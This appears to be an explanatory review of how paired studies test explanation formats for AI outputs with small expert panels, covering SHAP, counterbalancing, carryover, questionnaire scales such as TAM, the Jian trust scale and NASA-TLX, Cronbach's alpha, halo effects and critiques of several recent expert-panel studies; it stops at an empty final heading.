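# Do explanations help human experts? Paired studies of explanation formats with professionals

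## How a paired study with professionals works

Explainable AI is AI research that tries to show people why a model produced an output. Many of its intended users are professionals who have to act on these outputs, such as doctors reading a suggested diagnosis or fraud investigators reviewing suspicious payments. To learn whether an explanation helps them, developers often run a paired, or within-subjects, study with a small panel. They show each member two or more kinds of explanation and compare the ratings that each person gives.

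A monitoring model might flag a cryptocurrency transfer as possible money laundering, and an investigator must then escalate it or clear it. A bar chart could explain the flag by showing that the amount raised the model's score most, followed by the number of transfers that day and then the hour. A written account could instead describe how the money arrived from one wallet, went out within minutes to a dozen new ones, and came together again at a single address. This pattern is typical of layering, which is moving money through many steps to hide its origin. The chart and the account are two explanation formats, or ways of presenting the reasons for the same AI output. Na, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity*, showed a similar pair to 24 professionals. They argue that a large amount on its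 own is as consistent with a wealthy client's legitimate transfer as with theft or layering.

One format might help the investigator more than another in three ways. The investigator might find the account clearer and say that they trust it. They might make the right decision more often with it. Or their team might, over a year, close cases faster and miss fewer launderers. A format that helps in one of these ways may not help in the others. For example, a fluent account of a transfer that the model flagged in error may please the investigator but lead them to escalate an innocent customer.

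### Feature attribution and SHAP

The bar chart is a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each input a share of the model's score. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the most common method for computing these shares. SHAP starts with the model's average score, which is the best guess when nothing is known about a transaction. It then adds the transaction's features one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected score. The size of a change can depend on the order, since a time of 3 a.m. may matter little until the amount is known. SHAP therefore averages each feature's changes over every possible order. If the average score is 5 out of 100 and this transfer scores 80, the bars add up to 75.

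The SHAP bars describe the world only as far as the model is right about it. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a feature with a high SHAP value may be a proxy for an unmeasured factor rather than a cause. It adds that the explanations can be unstable for patients near a decision boundary, where professionals are likely to want help most.

SHAP charts can also be local or global. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) distinguish local explanations, which concern one output, from global ones, which concern the whole model. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Anomaly Detection in Banking Transactions* (2026) reports global figures. Averaged over all flagged transactions, the SHAP value was 0.412 for amount, 0.287 for frequency, 0.198 for change of location and 0.103 for hour. An investigator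 deciding about one transfer needs the local version, in which the hour might have the largest value.

Most studies use charts of this kind. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) examined 82 user studies. Feature importance appeared in 58 of them, and SHAP was the most common method, used in 17.

### What a study can measure

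Researchers can record what experts say, what they decide, or what happens in their work. Recording what experts say takes only a questionnaire, with items on trust, usefulness or mental effort.

Researchers measure reliance, which is whether a person follows the AI's advice, by recording decisions on cases whose right answers the researchers know. *An Overview of Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (Xai)* (2024), a guide to studies with users, describes experiments that count how often people agree with the system when it is wrong (over-trust) and reject it when it is right (under-trust). A trust rating cannot separate the two, because an expert who reports high trust may be following good or bad advice.

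Operational utility means a measurable improvement in real work, such as fewer errors or less time per case. Evidence of it is the hardest to get, because it takes a working system and something to compare it with. Most studies instead use simulated review, in which professionals judge prepared cases outside their job and without its consequences. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, surveyed 121 user studies, 35 of them with domain experts, and classed one of the 121 as a field experiment. Participants in that study used the system for four days and then evaluated it.

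An older scheme sorts studies by their participants and tasks. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed three levels, and researchers still use them:

- Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers pick a formal stand-in for interpretability, such as how few features a model uses, and score the method on that.
- Human-grounded evaluation typically gives lay people a simplified task, for instance choosing the better of two explanations, or predicting the model's output from an explanation.
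- Application-grounded evaluation puts real users on real tasks, such as doctors making diagnoses. Experts working on a shortened or partial version of the task also count.

A study in which investigators rate prepared cases doesn't fit neatly into one of Doshi-Velez and Kim's levels of evaluation. It uses the right people for an application-grounded evaluation, but they tie that level to results on the end task, such as better identification of errors. They give choosing between two explanations as an example of a human-grounded test, and using experts doesn't by itself turn a preference test into a test of the work. They also ask for a comparison with how well explanations written by people help others do the same task. Studies of two machine-made formats usually lack this baseline, so they can rank the formats without showing whether either is any good.

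### From recruitment to a difference score

Recruiting participants is the first step, and it constrains the rest of the study. *An Overview of Empirical Evaluation* distinguishes real users, who belong to the group the system is for, from proxy users, who stand in for them. For a system that monitors for money laundering, an anti-money-laundering investigator is a real user and a business student is a proxy. Participants' experience also matters, as do their ties to the developers, since colleagues have reasons to judge the system generously.

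The researchers then choose cases with enough detail for professionals to judge roughly as they would at work. The choice of cases also limits what the researchers can find. If the model is right in every case, a format that makes wrong flags persuasive will look like a success, because there are no wrong flags to mislead anyone.

Next, the researchers show the experts the formats, using either the same cases for each format or different ones. Na and colleagues gave their panel both formats for the same case. This guarantees equal cases, but the expert already knows the case when the second format appears, and the paper doesn't report which format came first. If each format has a different set of cases, every case is new to the expert, but the researchers must match the sets for difficulty.

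In each session of *MAESTRO* (2026), a study of conversational assistants, participants watched a tutorial and then went through four rounds, one per condition. Each round had a warm-up task, a main task without help from the researcher, and a survey. A ranking and a short interview followed, and the session took about 90 minutes in total. *Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026), a study of explanations for recommendations, removed each explanation from the screen before the questions appeared, so people answered from memory. The software logged how long the explanation was on screen, which the paper calls exposure rather than reading time.

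Participants usually rate each format on a scale of about five points. Some researchers also ask for a ranking, which forces a choice but requires everyone to have seen every format.

The last step is to subtract each person's score for one format from their score for the other, which removes their general leniency. Suppose a strict investigator gives the chart 2 and the written account 3, while a generous colleague gives them 4 and 5. Both rate the account one point higher. The banking study had no second format to compare. Five professionals reviewed SHAP explanations for 20 flagged transactions and gave them a mean score of 4.3 out of 5, which could mean that the charts were good or that the auditors were generous.

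### Counterbalancing with twelve experts

Suppose all twelve members of a panel see format A, the chart, with case set 1 and then format B, the written account, with case set 2. If B scores higher, it may be the better format, but the experts may also have warmed up, or set 2 may be easier. To separate these effects, researchers use counterbalancing, which means varying both the order of the formats and the case set each format is paired with. Two formats and two case sets require four groups, here of three experts each, and the researchers should assign experts to groups at random.

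This example uses invented numbers for the three influences. The written account's true advantage over the chart is 0.5 points. Experts rate whichever format comes second 0.4 points higher because they have got used to the task. Ratings are 0.6 points higher for set 2 than for set 1. The last column shows the B minus A difference that each group's ratings would then give.

| Group | First | Second | B minus A |
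|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A with set 1 | B with set 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | A with set 2 | B with set 1 | 0.3 |
| 3 | B with set 1 | A with set 2 | −0.5 |
| 4 | B with set 2 | A with set 1 | 0.7 |

If everyone had followed group 1's schedule, the researchers would have reported an effect of 1.5 points, three times the true one. If everyone had followed group 3's, they would have favored the wrong format. Rotating only the order (groups 1 and 4) cancels the 0.4-point order effect but leaves 1.1 points, because B still always has the easier cases. Rotating only the case sets (groups 1 and 2) cancels the 0.6-point case effect but leaves 0.9, because B still always comes second. Averaging all four groups gives the true effect, 0.5 points.

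Crossover trials in medicine use the same layout, with each patient receiving the treatments in one of several sequences. Rotating the order doesn't solve the problem of carryover, which *Multivariate Analysis of Data From Crossover Clinical Trials* defines as the lingering effect of the preceding treatment on the response in the current period. In an explanation study, the lingering effect is learning. Suppose working through the chart teaches experts which features matter, so that the written account makes more sense afterwards and gains an extra 0.4, while reading the account first does nothing for the chart. Groups 1 and 2 now show 1.9 and 0.7, and the panel's average rises from 0.5 to 0.7. Learning would cancel like any other order effect only if it were equal in both directions, and there is little reason to expect two quite different formats to teach the same amount.

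Drug researchers deal with carryover by leaving a washout period between treatments so that the first can wear off. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* describes this practice and restricts crossover trials to treatments whose effects disappear fairly soon. In a study of experts, a week's break may blur their memory of particular cases, but an insight about what to look for will probably survive it. Researchers can instead use only the first session, which carryover cannot affect, but then they are comparing six people with six others and lose the advantage of pairing.

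Comparing more formats requires more groups of participants. *Ptolemy* (2026), which compared three interfaces for exploring data, also had twelve participants. Three interfaces have six possible orders, so two people followed each order, and every interface came first, second and third four times. The study also rotated three datasets, pairing them with the interfaces as evenly as possible. With four conditions and four tasks, *MAESTRO* requires a number of participants divisible by 16. *Learning from How Users Interpret* likewise had 16 schedules. Its 80 French speakers divided evenly, with five on each schedule, but its 42 English speakers did not, with three on ten of the schedules and two on the other six. Twelve specialists would be too few to cover 16 schedules, which is a good practical reason for a small panel to compare only two formats.

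### Why panels are small

Twelve participants is a realistic number. Specialists are few, busy and expensive, and Doshi-Velez and Kim list lower pay as one advantage of testing lay people instead. *An Overview of Empirical Evaluation* reports an average sample of 764 across 23 studies that used paid online workers, and far fewer participants in studies with doctors or nurses, because researchers struggle to reach them. In the healthcare review by Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues, studies averaged 34.5 participants, and 21 of the quantitative studies (51%) had 16 or fewer.

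Pairing suits these conditions because each expert scores both formats. According to *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis*, a crossover trial can in theory match the precision of a trial with separate groups using half the participants. Often it needs even fewer, because two measurements on one person tend to vary less than measurements on two people. Twelve experts who see both formats can therefore give at least as much precision as 24 who see one each. Pairing reduces noise, but it can't remove bias from the panel or make twelve people from one or two employers representative of a profession.

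### How often anyone tests explanations on people

Most papers on explainability don't test their methods on people. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh, Hurley and colleagues worked with a librarian to search the Scopus database and found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. Of these, 253 had terms in the title or abstract that suggested an evaluation with people. The researchers read those, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the remaining 237 had tested their method on humans. That is 54% of the 237 and 0.7% of the original total.

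The 0.7% is probably too low. The search looked for phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment", but its published terms do not include "user study", so it would have missed abstracts that used only that phrase. The 18,254 papers must also include many that propose no explanation method and so had nothing to test. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7%. They also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five evaluated with users. The true share depends heavily on which papers one counts, but in both counts most papers did not test with people.

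Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and several relied on two or three domain experts. Many did not describe the participants' expertise or their relationship to the researchers. Some compared the new method with a plainly worse baseline that contained grammatical errors or flawed logic. Rotating orders and cases cannot fix such a comparison, because the new method would do better in every group.

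## What the questionnaires measure

Researchers cannot observe trust or usefulness directly, so they treat each as a construct, a quality they estimate from a person's answers to several questionnaire items, usually by averaging them. Using several items reduces the error if someone misreads one. Before relying on a scale, researchers should validate it by checking that answers to its items correlate and that the scores reflect the intended quality rather than a related one. A panel of twelve is too small for most of these checks. Researchers who study professionals therefore tend to borrow scales that others validated on larger groups, who were often rating quite different things, such as word processors or self-driving cars.

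### Usefulness and ease of use

According to the technology acceptance model (TAM), people's use of a technology depends on how useful and how easy to use they think it is. In *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, Davis (1989) developed a six-item scale to measure each belief. Perceived usefulness is how strongly a person believes a tool would improve their work, and its items include statements that the tool would raise their productivity or let them finish tasks more quickly. Perceived ease of use is how strongly a person believes using the tool would be free of effort. A typical item states that learning to operate the tool would be easy.

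Davis built the scales to predict whether people would use a system, and tested them on 152 users of four programs. The items within each scale agreed closely. Perceived usefulness had a correlation of 0.63 with how much people in one study said they already used a program, and of 0.85 with how much people in another predicted they would (1 would be a perfect match). For ease of use, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.59. Davis suggested that ease of use may lead people to use a program more by making it more useful, since they can get more done with less effort. In a replication, *Perceived Usefulness, Ease of Use, and Usage of Information Technology* (Adams, Nelson and Todd, 1992), 73 people rated three popular programs that the researchers expected to score highly on both scales. High scores on both make it harder to show that the scales measure different things, but the results still showed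 that they do.

These beliefs are worth measuring because a system cannot improve anyone's work if nobody uses it. Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw (1989) start from this point in *User Acceptance of Computer Technology*. After 14 weeks, perceived usefulness explained more than half of the variation in people's intentions to use the software in the study, while ease of use had a small effect that faded. Similarly, a fraud investigator who finds an explanatory chart useless will close it and read the raw transactions, however faithfully it describes the model. A poor rating from the people who would have to use a format is therefore a good reason to change it, but a good rating does not show that they would use it or work better if they did.

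Later versions of TAM also tried to explain the two beliefs. *A Theoretical Extension of the Technology Acceptance Model* (Venkatesh and Davis, 2000) introduced TAM2, which explains perceived usefulness partly by social influence, such as what colleagues expect, and partly by the system's relevance to the job and the quality of its output. Venkatesh and Davis surveyed 156 people at four organizations, once before a new system arrived and twice afterwards. *User Acceptance of Information Technology* (Venkatesh, Morris and colleagues, 2003) then merged eight models into the unified theory of acceptance and use of technology (UTAUT), which has close equivalents of usefulness and ease of use, and adds social influence and support from the organization.

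These additions suit staff whose employer is installing a system, but they work badly in a short trial. In *HugSelect*, Joonbakhsh, Adalı and colleagues (2026) gave TAM and TAM2 items to ten people who had spent ten minutes with a tool that recommends AI models and breaks down the score behind each recommendation. They were neutral about whether people around them would want them to use the tool and whether it would improve their image. Joonbakhsh and colleagues take this as a sign that adoption depends more on function than on social influence. But the participants' colleagues had presumably never heard of the tool, so the participants had no basis for any other answer.

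An expert who has read two explanations but never used the tool is even further from the people Davis studied. For this expert, an item about learning to operate the system measures, at best, how easy the text is to read, and the answer to an item about productivity is a forecast. Such forecasts can be useful. Davis and Venkatesh (2004), in *Toward preprototype user acceptance testing of new information systems*, found that usefulness ratings based only on a description of a system were close to ratings based on hands-on use and predicted usage months after installation. Ratings of ease of use, however, did need hands-on experience.

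Those people were judging a whole system, whereas participants in an explanation study compare two versions of one part. An investigator who rates the usefulness of an explained alert may mostly be rating the alert. Pairing cancels this out when two formats are compared, but a high score for a single format could just mean that investigators want alerts.

### Trust and distrust

The most common trust questionnaire in research on people and AI comes from Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000), who designed it to measure trust in automation rather than in AI. It has twelve items, which people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five express distrust, for instance that the system is deceptive, and seven express trust, for instance that it is dependable. In the original data, the two kinds of rating had correlations of about −0.95, so Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite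 ends of a single dimension. Many researchers therefore reverse the ratings on the five distrust items and average all twelve. They also often replace "system" with a term such as "AI", and rarely check whether the altered questionnaire still works.

Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, ran this check with 1,485 US residents recruited online. Each person watched one video of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. The AI worked well in one video and failed in the other. When the chatbot failed, it gave answers such as that 50 is bigger than 5,000. When the car failed, it seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. The researchers randomized which AI failed and which video came first. After each video, participants filled in the Jian scale with "AI" in place of "system".

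The researchers then used confirmatory factor analysis, which tests whether a proposed number of underlying qualities can account for the correlations among the items. A model with one quality fitted the data badly, and a model with two, trust and distrust, fitted better. The comparative fit index, which should be at least 0.95, rose from 0.887 to 0.952. The fit was still imperfect, because the RMSEA, another index, fell only from 0.157 to 0.103 and should be below 0.06. The scores did differ depending on whether the chatbot was right. Trust averaged 4.57 when it was right and 2.00 when it was wrong, while distrust averaged 2.31 when it was right and 4.81 when it was wrong.

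Across all the videos, trust and distrust correlated at −0.70, well short of the −1 expected of perfect opposites. Scharowski and colleagues advise researchers to report separate averages for trust and distrust and never to merge them. A low merged score could come from an expert who is suspicious or from one who is still undecided. In a comparison of formats, a written account might ease experts' suspicions about an alert without giving them a reason to rely on it, and only separate scores would show this.

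Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that the two factors could come from the wording of the items. All the distrust items are negative, and people sometimes misread negative statements, which can make such items cluster whatever they are about. Against this, they cite theory that separates trust from distrust. They also found that trust correlated at 0.41 with positive feelings and distrust at only −0.17. If distrust were simply the reverse of trust, its correlation would be about −0.41. The advice to keep the scores separate holds either way, since a merged score would mix two things even if one were only a reaction to wording. The scale can distinguish a chatbot that calls the sky brown from one that gets its facts right, but the validation doesn't show whether it can detect the much smaller difference between two explanations of the same fraud alert.

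Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, offer a shorter trust scale for explainable AI systems. It draws on Jian's scale and others. Its items cover whether the system is predictable, reliable and efficient, and whether the respondent likes using it to make decisions. Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, points out that this is a scale and not a procedure, so it cannot by itself show how an explanation affected anyone's trust.

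All these items measure reported trust, which is the trust people state in a questionnaire. Miller contrasts it with demonstrated trust, which people show by relying on a machine when they could do otherwise. In one design Miller describes, participants use an explanation to get to know two AI agents, one of which the researchers have made worse. Participants then choose an agent for each new task without seeing the agents' answers. If the explanation is good, they should choose the better agent more often.

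Miller argues that any study of how explanations affect trust needs a task with measurable performance, a risk that participants know about, and systems that vary in trustworthiness. Without that variation, a rise in trust means little, because a good explanation of a poor model should lower trust. Even a questionnaire study can include it. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025) had people rate two image classifiers. One scored 99% on one accuracy test and 80% on another, while the other scored 95% and 90% and deserved more trust. Risk is harder to create in simulated review, since nothing happens to an investigator who believes a wrong flag. Miller still wants researchers to collect reported trust, because an explanation shouldn't make people rely more on a system they say they distrust.

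### Satisfaction with an explanation

Hoffman and colleagues also wrote a scale for explanation satisfaction, which they define as how well users feel they understand the system. Its items include statements that the explanation "has sufficient detail", that it "seems complete", and that it lets the respondent judge when to trust the tool.

To validate the content, the questionnaire's developers asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable-AI researchers to mark each of nine draft items as essential, useful or unnecessary. The raters were mostly computer scientists and other researchers, with one test pilot. On average, between 72% and 80% of the raters in each professional group called an item essential or useful. This gives agreement scores of 0.43 to 0.60 on a scale from −1 to 1, where the usual threshold is 0.50. The developers dropped an item about irrelevant details, which many raters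 found confusing. It was the only negative item, so a respondent who agrees with everything now gets a perfect score.

Eight students and junior researchers then used the scale to rate explanations of everyday technology, such as how cruise control works. Some explanations were good, and others were deliberately sparse and partly wrong. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, a large gap that fell just short of statistical significance with so few people. This is thin support for a scale that researchers still use. The result suggests that people notice a plainly bad explanation of something familiar. A fluent but wrong explanation of an unfamiliar model is harder to notice, because people can feel they understand something when they don't.

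### Mental effort

Cognitive load is the mental effort a task demands. The standard questionnaire for it is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate six subscales, usually from 0 to 100:

- Mental demand is how much thinking, remembering and searching the task took.
- Physical demand is how much bodily activity it took.
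- Temporal demand is how rushed the person felt.
- Performance is how well they think they did, with a high score for doing badly.
- Effort is how hard they had to work to reach that performance.
- Frustration is how irritated, stressed or discouraged they felt.

In the original procedure, people also compare all 15 pairs of subscales and pick the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. The number of times they pick a subscale becomes its weight in the final average. Many researchers skip this step and weight the six ratings equally.

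The ratings cover the whole task, so a difficult case will produce a high load score with any explanation. The subscales are often more informative than the average, because the average can hide changes that cancel out. For example, a long written account might make an investigator feel more rushed but leave them less to work out, and the average would stay the same.

A complaint in an interview is less direct evidence of mental effort than a questionnaire rating. An expert who calls the written account too long may have been bored rather than taxed. Others may have found it just as tiring without mentioning it, and the complaint doesn't include a rating of the chart for comparison. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026), 166 online shoppers compared two explanations of why an AI had judged a product review to be fake or genuine,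 one written and one that highlighted words in the review. In open comments, some shoppers called the written explanations wordy or repetitive. Yet when everyone answered two items on mental effort, they rated the written explanations less demanding on average, the opposite of what a researcher might have concluded from the complaints alone.

### Confidence in a decision and in the system

Questionnaires use the word "confident" to measure several different things. The Jian scale uses the item "I am confident in the AI" to measure trust. Naveed and colleagues asked participants which explanation made them more confident in classifying the review, and counted the answer towards "decision support". Decision confidence is narrower than either of these and means how sure a person says they are of a particular decision.

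Confidence in a decision and confidence in the system can move in opposite directions. Suppose a written explanation shows that the model wrongly flagged a company's payroll transfer as money laundering. The investigator is now more confident in clearing the transfer and less confident in the model. If the researchers asked only how confident the investigator felt, either a high or a low answer would be reasonable.

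Quan and Chin (2026), in *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*, measured confidence in decisions and opinions of the tool at different times. Participants chose between two options, some with help from an AI assistant that summarized their notes. They rated their confidence after each choice, and those with the assistant rated its usefulness and ease of use only at the end, on UTAUT items. Asking about confidence after every choice also lets researchers check whether people were surer when they were right, which a single rating at the end cannot show.

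### Cronbach's alpha

Papers usually support a scale by reporting Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how far its items agree with one another. For a scale with k items:

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the items' variances / variance of the total score)

If the items are unrelated, the variance of the total is the sum of the items' variances, and alpha is 0. If people who score high on one item also score high on the rest, the total varies more, and alpha rises towards 1. Take three items that each have a variance of 1. If every pair correlates at 0.5, the total has a variance of 6, and alpha is 1.5 × (1 − 3/6) = 0.75. Six such items would have an alpha of 0.86, even though the individual items are no better. Researchers commonly accept 0.7 or more.

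A high alpha shows that answers to the items are correlated, but it doesn't show what the items measure. Respondents will give similar ratings to statements that a chart is clear, easy to follow and easy to understand because the statements mean almost the same thing. The ratings would be just as similar if respondents were really judging the chart's colors.

With ten respondents, alpha can also depend on a single person. Suppose nine experts each answer two items, and each of the nine possible pairs of the scores 3, 4 and 5 occurs once. The two items are uncorrelated, so alpha is 0. If a tenth expert dislikes the whole tool and answers 1 to both items, alpha rises to 0.73, which is above the usual threshold of 0.7.

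Joonbakhsh and colleagues, with ten participants, report alphas from 0.72 to 0.95. The 0.72 is for a two-item scale, and with so few participants its standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.13 to 0.93. Scharowski and colleagues had 2,970 completed questionnaires, and their interval for the trust items runs from 0.94 to 0.95. High alphas vary less than low ones in small samples, but they can still be uninformative. The 0.95 in the ten-person study is for perceived usefulness, where all 40 answers were either "strongly agree" (15) or "agree" (25). The alpha is high because people who chose "strongly agree" once tended to choose it again. Because no answers were critical, it can't show whether the scale would separate a useful tool from a useless one. Joonbakhsh and colleagues treat their alphas as descriptive only.

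### When all the ratings rise together

A halo effect occurs when a general impression of something influences every specific judgment about it. If an expert likes the written account, they may rate it as clearer, more useful and more trustworthy without considering each quality separately. Naveed and colleagues checked whether their ratings overlapped in this way, which few explainability studies do. The table gives their results for six scales. A positive mean favors the written explanations, and the maximum is 2. The correlations are corrected for measurement error.

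| Scale | Mean preference | Alpha | Correlation with satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 1.33 | 0.86 | – |
| Understandability | 1.31 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Trust | 1.22 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Decision support | 1.20 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Persuasiveness | 1.04 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Cognitive load (reversed) | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.35 |

The first five rows look much more like one preference measured five times than like five separate results. "Understandability" and "satisfaction" correlate at 0.99, so they measure almost the same thing. Every alpha is acceptable, and a paper that reported only alphas would have claimed six separate advantages for written explanations. Naveed and colleagues mention halo effects, but they keep the six scales on theoretical grounds and call the differences between them provisional.

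Cognitive load had a low correlation with the other measures, and some of this may be due to confusion, as with the negative items on the Jian scale. Its items were the only ones on which agreement was a criticism, for example that an explanation was "more mentally demanding". Participants answered on a scale from "Much better Language-based" to "Much better Word-highlighting", and it isn't obvious which end to choose for the more demanding explanation.

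Ratings can also rise together because one quality produces another, as when a clear explanation earns trust, but it is hard to tell when this has happened. In an earlier experiment, *Explanation matters* (Hamm, Klesel and colleagues, 2023), people detected forged signatures with an AI's help, and a randomly chosen group saw SHAP explanations. The explanations only slightly increased how explainable people found the AI. People who found it more explainable also trusted it more and thought it more useful, and the researchers conclude that perceived explainability has a strong effect on both. But the experiment randomized only who saw the explanations, so a general liking for the AI could have produced the same pattern, and enjoyment was in fact related to perceived explainability.

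Some of the overlap is in the items themselves: Hoffman and colleagues' satisfaction scale has one item on usefulness and another on knowing when to trust, and their trust scale has one on liking. A panel of twelve is too small to separate these qualities with factor analysis. Researchers can instead include an item on which the preferred format should score worse. For example, a long written account should take more time to scan than a chart with four bars. If the experts who prefer the account also rate it as quicker to scan, they are probably not judging each quality separately.

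### "Clear" or "clearer"

Most scales use absolute items, such as "this explanation is clear", and participants rate each format separately. Naveed and colleagues used comparative items instead. Participants saw both explanations next to the review and judged which was easier to understand, on a five-point scale from "much better" for one format to "much better" for the other.

Comparative wording has advantages for a small panel. People who would give both formats 5 out of 5 can still say which they prefer. The wording also removes leniency and order effects, because each person judges both formats at once.

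Comparative ratings don't show how good either format is on its own. In the fake-review study, the mean of 1.31 for understandability is a strong preference, but some participants commented that they couldn't make sense of the highlighting. Participants may prefer a format to one they can't understand even if the preferred format is poor. Showing the two side by side also makes the contrast obvious, and participants may guess which one the researchers designed.

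Comparative items on trust have a further problem. One of Naveed and colleagues' items was that the explanation "made me believe the AI made the right decision". A format should get credit for this belief only when the AI is right, as it was about every review in this study.

Researchers can keep most of the advantages of both kinds of item by collecting absolute ratings of every format before asking for a direct comparison. If the comparison comes first, experts may adjust their ratings to match the favorite they named.

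## Small panels that only rate explanations

The easiest way to ask experts about explanations is to show them a few and collect only ratings. The researchers need some prepared cases and a questionnaire. They don't have to establish the right decision for any case, because the experts aren't asked to make decisions. Developers of new explanation methods often add such a panel at the end of a technical paper.

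### A panel on crypto transactions

Na and colleagues published a study of this kind in January 2026. They built RDLI (Relational Domain-Logic Integration), a system that flags suspicious cryptocurrency transactions and explains each flag. A language model first uses experts' descriptions of laundering patterns to label the transaction with a type of anomaly, two narrower categories and some keywords. A search module looks for related news, such as a regulator's warning. The system then picks the chain of labels that best matches the transaction and the news, and presents it as a written rationale.

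The panel had 24 members with experience in virtual assets, anomaly detection and compliance. They reviewed two scenarios in which funds moved in complicated ways between addresses. For each scenario, they saw two explanations of the same flag, a feature-based baseline that summarized the transaction's observable attributes and the written RDLI rationale. They rated trust, perceived usefulness, perceived ease of use, consistency, explainability, clarity and acceptance intention, using three to five items per construct on a five-point scale. Na and colleagues adapted the items from validated questionnaires and added comprehension checks.

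The paper reports that the written rationale did significantly better than the baseline on all six constructs in both scenarios. The same 24 people gave all the ratings, and a halo effect could have raised them together, so the twelve differences are not independent confirmations.

The paper gives test statistics, some with p-values that need recalculating, but no average ratings or standard deviations, so readers can't tell whether the panel found the baseline useless or only slightly worse. It also omits the order in which the experts saw the explanations. The rationale may have been rated higher because it came second, after the experts had puzzled over the attributes.

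Na and colleagues describe the rationale as better on all the constructs evaluated, but they do not report results for the seventh construct, acceptance intention, or say why they left it out. Of the seven, it comes closest to measuring whether the experts would use the explanations.

The paper also reports that the baseline put a heavy cognitive burden on experts because they had to work out the intent behind a transaction from scattered attributes. This finding came from comments, and none of the seven scales measured mental effort. The complaint is specific enough for a developer to act on, but the paper doesn't report how many of the 24 made it.

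The ratings support only the claim that professionals who looked at two suspicious cases preferred one explanation to another. No investigator closed a case in this study, no auditor examined a file, and the researchers report no times or errors. In the section with these results, "Validating Operational Utility with Domain Experts", they accurately call the exercise a simulated forensic review, but they end by stating that the results "confirm that RDLI delivers the level of audit readiness" that regulated finance requires.

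### Ratings without a comparison

Many panels see only one kind of explanation. *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019), an earlier study at Rabobank, a large Dutch bank, proposed explaining an alert by showing similar past cases. Its dashboard plots each past case as a dot. More similar cases are closer to the new alert, and the color shows whether a case turned out to be fraud. Four fraud analysts tried the dashboard one at a time, thinking aloud, and then rated it on Davis's scales. Perceived usefulness averaged 5.64 out of 7. A second score, labeled "perceived utility" in the paper but presumably ease of use, averaged 5.96.

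The dashboard also displayed the model's confidence and a SHAP chart, so the analysts rated all three together, and they had no version without the dots for comparison. The paper's evidence that the dots help people process alerts comes from simulated users. A formula replaced the analyst and calculated a confidence score from how many of the similar past cases were fraudulent, giving closer cases more weight. On three of four datasets, including the bank's own fraud data, this score mostly ranked alerts better than the model's confidence score did. The dots therefore contain useful information, but four usefulness ratings can't show whether real analysts would use it as the formula does.

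In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, Khalid, Hussain and colleagues (2026) asked 12 cardiologists to rate reports on individual heartbeats. Their software computes SHAP values for features of the heart's electrical signal, and a language model turns the largest values into a short report. The cardiologists all saw the same reports in randomized order and responded to five statements. The table shows how many agreed with each.

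| Statement | Agreed, of 12 |
|---|---|
| The explanation of a normal beat is plausible | 11 |
| The report increases trust | 11 |
| The explanation of an abnormal beat is clear | 10 |
| I would be comfortable using it as a diagnostic aid | 9 |
| It provides new clinical insights | 7 |

The researchers did not measure the cardiologists' trust in a prediction either with or without a report, so they could not calculate an increase. The cardiologists had to imagine how they would have felt without the report. The researchers could have asked for a rating before and after showing each report, which would have taken a few more minutes. They calculate that the 95% confidence interval for 11 out of 12 is 61.5% to 99.8%, and they describe the survey as formative, not as clinical validation. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they write that the survey confirms that the reports "technically resolve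 the black box issue".

Algeffari, Alhasson and Alharbi (2026) had an even smaller panel and claim much less in *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*. They trained models to classify whether patients' diabetes was in remission after weight-loss surgery, and five clinicians from one institution rated SHAP charts of the best model. Mean ratings on seven items ranged from 3.60 to 4.60 out of 5. The researchers call this result hypothesis-generating and the clinicians' willingness to use the tool hypothetical.

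The item with the highest mean rating, 4.60, was about whether the features in the charts were consistent with established clinical knowledge. Some of this agreement was guaranteed, because the model's inputs included the patient's current HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, and the definition of remission requires an HbA1c below 6.5%. Any chart that shows blood sugar as a reason for classifying someone as in remission will look sensible to a clinician. Algeffari and colleagues acknowledge that such features are nearly tautological. Experts can recognize an implausible chart, but a chart may look right to them only because the model has learned the definition.

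### Developers' guesses about users

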